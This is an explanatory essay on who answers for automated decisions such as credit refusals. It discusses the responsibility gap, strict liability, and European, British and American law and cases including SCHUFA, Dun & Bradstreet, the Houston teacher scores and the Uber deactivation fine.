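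The records could be public, like the environmental impact statements that American agencies publish for comment, or private until a regulator or court demands them. Companies would probably prefer to keep them private, since the records reveal their strategy. They also have an incentive to write the records to satisfy a future judge, or to alter them after a complaint arrives. A lender could publish a hash of each document on the day it was written, as it would for the model, so that any later change could be detected, though this would not ensure that the original was accurate.

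### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands how lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, the ability to explain a result can matter less than the ability to produce and verify it. He proposed that regulators restrict each machine-learning model to the tasks on which researchers have tested it.

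This comparison supports Kroll, who also draws on medicine. Nobody can foresee every result of a treatment, yet doctors face punishment if they fall below an accepted standard of care. A drug's manufacturer answers for its trials and the doctor for prescribing it, and neither has to explain the chemistry in full.

But a drug trial tests more than accuracy. Researchers give the drug to a randomly chosen half of the patients and compare the two halves to learn whether it helps. A lender that tests its model on past borrowers learns only whether the scores were accurate for people it had already accepted. The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective would have passed such a test, because it fitted the records, but it could have killed patients if a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home. Amsterdam's welfare model did well on old cases but failed within months on live ones. London's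 standard is therefore demanding for credit, because a lender would have to try its model on real applicants, including some it would normally refuse, and keep monitoring the results.

Even then, Lazar's objection to the medical comparison still holds, because the lender and the applicant may want different things.

### Can everyone involved avoid blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It goes roughly as follows:

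1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot, in principle, predict what it will do.
3. So when it does harm, nobody is responsible.

Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that its usual ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

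The second premise fits machines that keep learning as they work. It fits the lender's model less well, because the model stays fixed between updates and staff can test it on any file before using it. They cannot foresee every refusal, but they can foresee the kinds of mistake it will make and roughly how many. If tests show that it is wrong about one applicant in five, the lender should expect it to make mistakes in use. Kroll adds that people can review and constrain a system even when they cannot foresee exactly how it will interact with the world.

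The first premise is also doubtful as a condition for accountability. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports Helen Nissenbaum's view that people can be accountable for harm done by their subordinates, pets or machines without being responsible for it themselves. A dog owner has to answer to a neighbour the dog has bitten, even if the bite was unexpected.

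Nissenbaum worried that people who ought to answer would find ways not to. Cooper and colleagues, working with her, revisited the four barriers to accountability she described in 1996 and found that machine learning has strengthened each one.

The source of a mistake is hard to find when many people work on a model. One group frames the problem and collects the data, another trains the model, and a third monitors it. They often start from a model that a different company trained for general use. A bias may enter with the data and grow at later stages. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can meet, a more hopeful view than Matthias's.

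Bugs used to be mistakes in the code, but developers can now say that errors are part of a statistical method, and this claim is more plausible than it was in 1996. Suppose engineers promise that a tumour-detection program will be 94 per cent accurate, and it is. If 10,000 people use it, 600 get a wrong result, and the engineers can tell each of them that the program is working as specified. Cooper and colleagues describe this as blaming the computer, because people chose to accept the 6 per cent error rate and then treat it as a fact of nature. They also note that when someone rejects one excuse, a company can switch to the other, calling an error either a bug or an expected result of the statistical method.

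Training also involves chance. Changing the order in which a program reads its training data can produce a model that behaves differently, so a developer may blame a missed tumour on bad luck. Kroll argues that developers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses random numbers, and that failing to do so when it matters is malpractice.

These barriers come mostly from habits and contracts, so they can change. Cooper and colleagues cite discrimination as an example. Computer scientists could have dismissed it as an unavoidable defect of the data, but many came to regard it as something developers must look for and correct.

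### Compensation without proof of fault

The fourth barrier is that companies claim strong ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for what it does. Cooper and colleagues suggest *strict liability* for a range of harms that are hard to trace to one person. A victim would not have to show that anybody was careless, and nobody would have to understand the model. Whoever was in the best position to prevent the harm would pay for it, and so would have a reason to take great care.

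Holding an organisation responsible for its model works best when the harm is plain, as when a driverless car hits a cyclist. It is harder when a lender refuses a loan, because the applicant would still have to show that the refusal was wrong, and nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. She could claim for a factual error, such as a stranger's default in her file. Without such an error, a court or regulator could only estimate how many creditworthy people the lender turns away.

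Suppose it did so, and the lender had to pay *c* for each refused applicant who would have repaid. Lending to someone with a repayment chance of *p* is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* to the lender, where *g* is its gain on a repaid loan and *l* its loss on a default. Refusing her costs it *pc* on average. The lender does better to lend when

*p* ≥ *l*/(*g* + *l* + *c*).

If *g* and *l* are equal and *c is* half their size, the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and the woman just qualifies. Liability would have got her the loan by making refusals more expensive, but nobody would have had to justify the 0.40. Cooper and colleagues similarly distinguish being liable, which means compensating the victim, from being accountable, which means coming forward to answer for what one did. A company that treats the payments as a business expense can be liable without being accountable.

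### Who has the records?

Kroll observes that information about how people designed a system almost always exists, but those who need it for a review generally cannot get it. The lender may have this problem if it buys its scores from a specialist firm, because that firm holds the training data, the test results and the list of rejected alternatives. Cooper and colleagues report that such suppliers refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy. If the supplier built on another company's general-purpose model, it may not have the records either.

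The effect of missing records then depends on who bears the burden of proof. They protect the lender if the woman has to prove that it was careless, but count against it if it has to prove that it took care. Putting the burden on the lender gives it a reason to demand the records from its supplier before signing a contract. This seems fairer, because the lender, unlike the applicant, can choose the supplier, but it may favour large banks, which have the bargaining power to obtain such records.

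### Answering to a regulator or to the applicant

Cooper and colleagues follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, who uses the term *forum* for whoever can demand an account and judge it. The forum can be the people harmed, or lawyers, journalists or officials acting for them. On this view, a lender that answers fully to a regulator is accountable even if it tells the woman nothing.

Lechterman shows how misleading that can be with Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's finding that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. He explains the disagreement over the bank by distinguishing two relationships. Someone who delegates power can ask for an account of how it was used, and someone who has been wronged can demand an answer from whoever did it. A regulator that licenses a lender can ask for the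 first kind of account, but a refused applicant has a claim of the second kind, which the regulator cannot simply settle for her.

A regulator can still read the lender's records, hire specialists and compare thousands of cases for her, none of which she could do herself. Cryptographic proofs would make its work more useful. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, a proof of which version of a model is running would let an auditor confirm that it is the version outsiders evaluated. The woman could then check that the lender had used the approved model on her file.

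But the regulator approves a model on its overall record. If it accepts a model that is right about 80 per cent of applicants, each of the 20 per cent the model misjudges can still receive a valid proof that the lender used an approved rule. Lechterman also points out that accountability only checks conduct against a standard, and cannot settle what the standard should be when people disagree about it. A lender might fully satisfy its regulator while using a measure of fairness that the woman has good reason to reject.

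How much more the lender owes her depends on why it owes her anything. Lazar would accept much of this arrangement, since he allows elected representatives to receive explanations on the public's behalf. Vredenburgh would not, because the woman still does not know what to change or what to dispute. Lechterman calls the lack of ways to appeal against automated decisions "a glaring source of injustice", and a regulator's approval does not give her a way to appeal. She would need to put her case to somebody with the power to reverse the refusal, and that person would need to know more than that the model had passed its tests.

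## What have courts and legislatures required of automated decisions?

The law where a refused applicant lives determines whether she can make a lender explain or review its decision. Some courts have ruled that an institution may not decide by a method it cannot explain. Other courts and legislatures allow complex methods but still require an explanation.

The problem of unexplained decisions is older than machine learning. Spain turned away two Algerians married to Spanish citizens because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared border database. The database was simple, and the only thing missing was a reason that someone could check. In his speech *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, Biltgen (2024), a judge of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), recounts that the court ruled in 2006 that Spain could not refuse entry on the alerts alone. It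 first had to check whether the two posed a genuine and serious threat. Advocate General Kokott, the court's adviser in the case, warned that copying an alert would leave the decision to whoever had entered it and repeat any mistake they had made.

### Systems that may not decide alone

In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public bodies make more individual decisions by algorithm alone. Opponents objected that officials would give up their own judgment, and that a self-learning algorithm might rewrite its rules until officials no longer knew which rules they were applying. The Council upheld the law because of the limits that came with it:

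- The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the person affected can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If a public body cannot reveal how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it may not decide by that algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal to the public body, which may not rely on the algorithm alone the second time, and then to a judge, who can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
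- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health.
- The public body must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case.

The Council concluded from the last condition that a public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval.

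Under this ban, a tax office could still use a model like the lender's, which stays fixed between updates, if staff checked and approved every new version. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle, because it also applies to fixed models. If explaining a decision "in detail" means describing how the model combined the facts, an office could not do so for a large neural network. The ruling covers only decisions that an algorithm makes alone for a public body.

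The CJEU considered machine learning in police work in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a human rights group's challenge to the Belgian law implementing an EU directive. Under the directive, airlines send passenger records to national police units, which compare them with databases and with "pre-determined" criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. It reasoned that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention or review.

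The court's second reason could apply more widely. Because artificial intelligence is opaque, it said, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. That would make the individual review that the directive requires pointless, and might deprive passengers of their right to an effective remedy, particularly if they suspected discrimination.

Human review matters a great deal here because, according to Biltgen, five out of six people whom the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. Suppose a system flagged a passenger because he paid cash at the last minute for a flight on a route that drug traffickers use. An officer who sees only the flag, and not the reason for it, doesn't know to look for an innocent explanation such as a funeral.

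How much machine learning the ruling excludes is unclear. In *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Janneke Gerards calls the passage ambiguous and thinks it allows police to set criteria with machine learning only under very strict conditions. If the court's first reason is decisive, the ruling excludes only systems that keep changing without review, but if the second is, it also counts against a fixed model that nobody can understand. Gerards also doubts that relying on officers' experience would prevent discrimination, since people stereotype too, and sees more value in the procedural safeguards the court added.

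One of these safeguards is that passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not disclose the actual criteria at that stage. Once a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. Most explanations from lenders reveal less than this. But the court was interpreting a directive on passenger data, so the ruling does not directly bind banks.

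### Scores that teachers could not check

An American court objected mainly to secrecy in how the Houston school district rated its teachers. The ratings depended partly on a score that a private company, SAS, calculated by comparing the progress of pupils' test results with the state average. SAS converted each score into an index based on the ratio of the score to its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Teachers whose index was below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and between 20 and 25 per cent of those teachers left in each of three school years.

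The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. Under the US Constitution, a public employer that wants to dismiss a teacher with a protected job must give the reason in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge found ample evidence for the teachers' claim that they had not been given enough detail. SAS kept its software secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. The union's expert had far more access to the computer code than a teacher would, and still could not reproduce the scores. The district also admitted that mistakes could occur and that it would not promptly correct a score found to be wrong.

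The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to replicate their scores to the last decimal point. The scores ran to two decimal places, and the judge replied that an error of one hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating (quoted in Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*). For example, a teacher with an index of −2.01 would get the lowest rating, but one with −2.00 would not. When a public agency makes such important decisions with secret algorithms, the judge wrote, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy".

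The judge had only refused to dismiss this claim, and had granted part of the district's motion. The district settled in October 2017, before trial, agreeing to stop using the scores and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees (American School & University, *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, 2017). The ruling also depends on constitutional limits on public employers, so it gives a loan applicant no rights against a private lender.

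A complex model could pass the test that Houston's scores failed. If SAS had released its software and data, an expert could have rerun the calculation and confirmed the score of −2.01, even if nobody could explain in plain words why it was not −1.50. A cryptographic proof could have shown that SAS ran its program correctly, but not that it used the right data, and the judge's definition of an accurate score required both.

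The opinion also mentions *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a computerised risk score in sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Much of the law depends on whether a score decides a case or somebody only takes it into account.

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, is the main European law on automated decisions about individuals. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

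An institution could avoid these duties if it could divide a decision between two companies. In Germany, a bank refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but would not say which facts it had used or how much weight it had given each. It called the method a trade secret and argued that only the bank had made a decision. But the bank did not have the information she wanted.

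The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A low score almost always led the bank in this case to refuse a loan. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU took that description from the German court that referred the case. The CJEU therefore did not have to settle how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision.

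Suppose one lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants whose score is below its threshold, while another has loan officers who read each file and approve 30 of every 100 such applicants. The first lender's score would clearly count as a decision, but the second lender's might not. The rule therefore gives lenders a reason to employ reviewers, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether those reviewers use their own judgment. The experiments with apartment prices suggest that even people who are free to correct a model may miss its worst mistakes.

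### What a lender must explain

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that it did not. Only recital 71, in the law's non-binding preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and they thought the binding articles promised only general information about how a system works. Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

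The CJEU took a view close to Selbst and Powles's in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had automatically assessed her as unable to afford it. The court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, and held that Article 15 gives them a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result in their case.

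The explanation must cover the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, and it must be concise and easy to understand. The court ruled that a company cannot comply by sending people a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, either of which would tell most people very little. It also ruled that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. People must at least be able to tell which of their personal data the system used.

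The court added that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. The lender might therefore comply by listing the facts it used about the woman who scored 0.40 and telling her that she would have scored 0.50 with debts 2,000 lower. This would be brief and true, but it would not justify the refusal or reliably reveal errors in her file. The court required an explanation to help people contest decisions, so a judge could reasonably ask for more. Górski would interpret the right more broadly, to include a legal justification.

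The court did not say what should happen if a lender cannot explain its model accurately and understandably. Since a model's complexity does not excuse the lender from explaining it, the lender would presumably have to stop making decisions with that model alone or switch to one it can explain. The duty to explain could then have the same effect as the French ban, except that the lender would first have a chance to explain its model. But if the lender only has to show how changing a fact would change the score, it could comply with nearly any model by changing that fact and running the model again.

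Another part of Article 15 entitles people to the personal data a company holds about them, so that they can check it. This right may help the woman more than the explanation does if the lender has made a factual error, such as recording a stranger's default as hers.

### Trade secrets and false explanations

CK also had reason to think that the explanation she received was untrue. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit, and said that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. Yet the phone company had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who said that she needed to know:

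- the personal data behind each factor in her score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had used that rule. This is a sensible test, because far fewer formulas fit a year's worth of scores than fit a single one. But the list would expose other people's data, and the company said its method was a trade secret.

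The CJEU required the company to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. This ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. If an authority examined the woman's lender, it could check the full formula and let her see only the most important factors, but she would have to trust the authority that the explanation was true.

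The French Council held that a public body that cannot disclose how its algorithm works may not rely on it alone to make decisions, whereas a company under the GDPR can keep using its algorithm and may be able to keep parts of it secret. That difference is defensible, because public bodies make rules that people must obey and have less of a claim to commercial secrecy. It is harder to defend when a public body buys its scores from a private company, as Houston did.

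### Rights that do not depend on full automation

Two newer European laws cover decisions that people help make. The first is the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18(8) applies whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation that covers the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

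The directive also limits what the lender may consider. As Górski notes, the assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate. Under this rule, a lender would find it hard to defend considering which web browser an applicant uses, however well that predicted repayment. The rule addresses whether the grounds for a decision are fair, which a duty to explain does not.

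The second law, the AI Act, gives people a right under Article 86 to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that are based on most of the Act's listed high-risk systems and that significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring is on the list, but Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that refused borrowers must therefore use the Consumer Credit Directive. The words "to the extent" leave some room to argue otherwise if the directive's explanation omits something that Article 86 requires. People rejected by an employer's software are more likely to need Article 86, because they have no law like the credit directive.

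The AI Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). In December 2026, companies therefore did not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for designing and documenting these systems. It is less certain whether people could already use Article 86, because it gives a right to the person affected rather than setting a requirement for the system, but applies only if the system is high-risk. A rejected job applicant could still use the GDPR if software alone had made the decision.

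### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has changed its rules on automated decisions. Since February 2026, companies have been able to make significant decisions by automated means on more legal grounds, although decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted. Companies must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person had any meaningful involvement in it, so the rules would still apply if a clerk approved every output without looking. British courts may consider the ruling in CK's case, but it does not bind them.

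In the United States, an applicant who is refused a loan is entitled to the specific principal reasons, whether a person or a computer made the decision. This rule comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation states that telling her she failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient. If she scored 0.40 and needed 0.50, the lender would have to tell her, for example, that her debts were too high for her income and that she had moved too often.

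The regulation makes no exception for complex models. A lender that uses one has to work out the principal reasons for its decision, and different explanation programs can give different answers. The lender need not tell her in the notice how much each reason counted, what change would have got her the loan, or why it thinks house moves are relevant. Unlike the European credit directive, the regulation does not entitle her to a review by a person.

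| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant decisions made solely by automated means, including scores on which others draw strongly | An explanation of the procedure and principles applied; usually human intervention and a chance to contest |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review |
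| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems, where no other EU law gives the right | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit by any method | The specific principal reasons |

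Reasons given to one applicant rarely reveal that a lender treats a whole group worse. American law has addressed this partly through *disparate impact*, the principle that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. Federal support for this principle weakened in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. States have their own laws, and Massachusetts announced its settlement with the student lender Earnest three months after the order. An applicant's protection against unequal outcomes may therefore depend on her state.

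### The fine against Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty in this field. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts, temporarily when it suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently when customers gave them low ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions. The decisions significantly affected drivers, who could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

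The authority also objected to the lack of reasons. Its spokesman Mark Schenkel told the news service MLex that drivers had too little information to understand and challenge the deactivations (Newman, 2026, *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*). Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It said its policies include human reviews and opportunities for drivers to dispute decisions. The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026).

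Neither finding depends on how complex Uber's software was, so using an interpretable model would not protect a company from such a fine. A rule that blocks every driver whose average rating falls below a fixed number is easy to understand, but it would still break the law if Uber applied it without human involvement or adequate reasons. The penalty does give companies a strong reason to find out which of their decisions nobody reviews.

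### Do these duties help people?

*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2024) examined cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. The cases raised questions about which decisions the GDPR's right covers, what an explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against other interests. Metikoš and Ausloos argue that many similar questions remain open under the AI Act's right. The ruling in CK's case has since resolved some of the GDPR questions, notably by requiring authorities or courts to examine trade secrets case by case.

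The main cases also show that enforcing a right can take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK enough information. The authority responsible for enforcing that decision then refused, on the ground that the company had already complied, even though it had told her nothing more. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, and the court in Vienna still had to apply the ruling to her case. The complaint on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers dates from 2020, six years before the fine. Houston's teachers sued in 2014 and settled in 2017, after the district had stopped using the scores.

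These cases are not typical, because disputes people settle quickly never reach a high court. A lender that receives a request may find a default recorded by mistake and correct the file within a week, and no court judgment would mention it. To measure how well the duties work, researchers would need to know how many people ask for explanations, how many then contest the decision, and how many of the decisions lenders reverse were wrong. They could not learn any of this by counting the letters lenders send.

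The duties may have more effect on how institutions choose their models. Górski cites research on banks and their supervisors in which legal requirements were one of the main reasons for adopting internal rules on explanation. He also cites a survey of AI in legal practice, where effectiveness mattered more than explanation when no law required one. Selbst and Barocas similarly suspected that American credit models had stayed simple because lenders had to give reasons for refusals. If they are right, the requirement benefits even applicants who ignore those reasons, because the lender had to choose a model that let it state the main reasons for a refusal. This evidence is indirect, and lenders may also have kept their models simple because complex ones predicted repayment little better.
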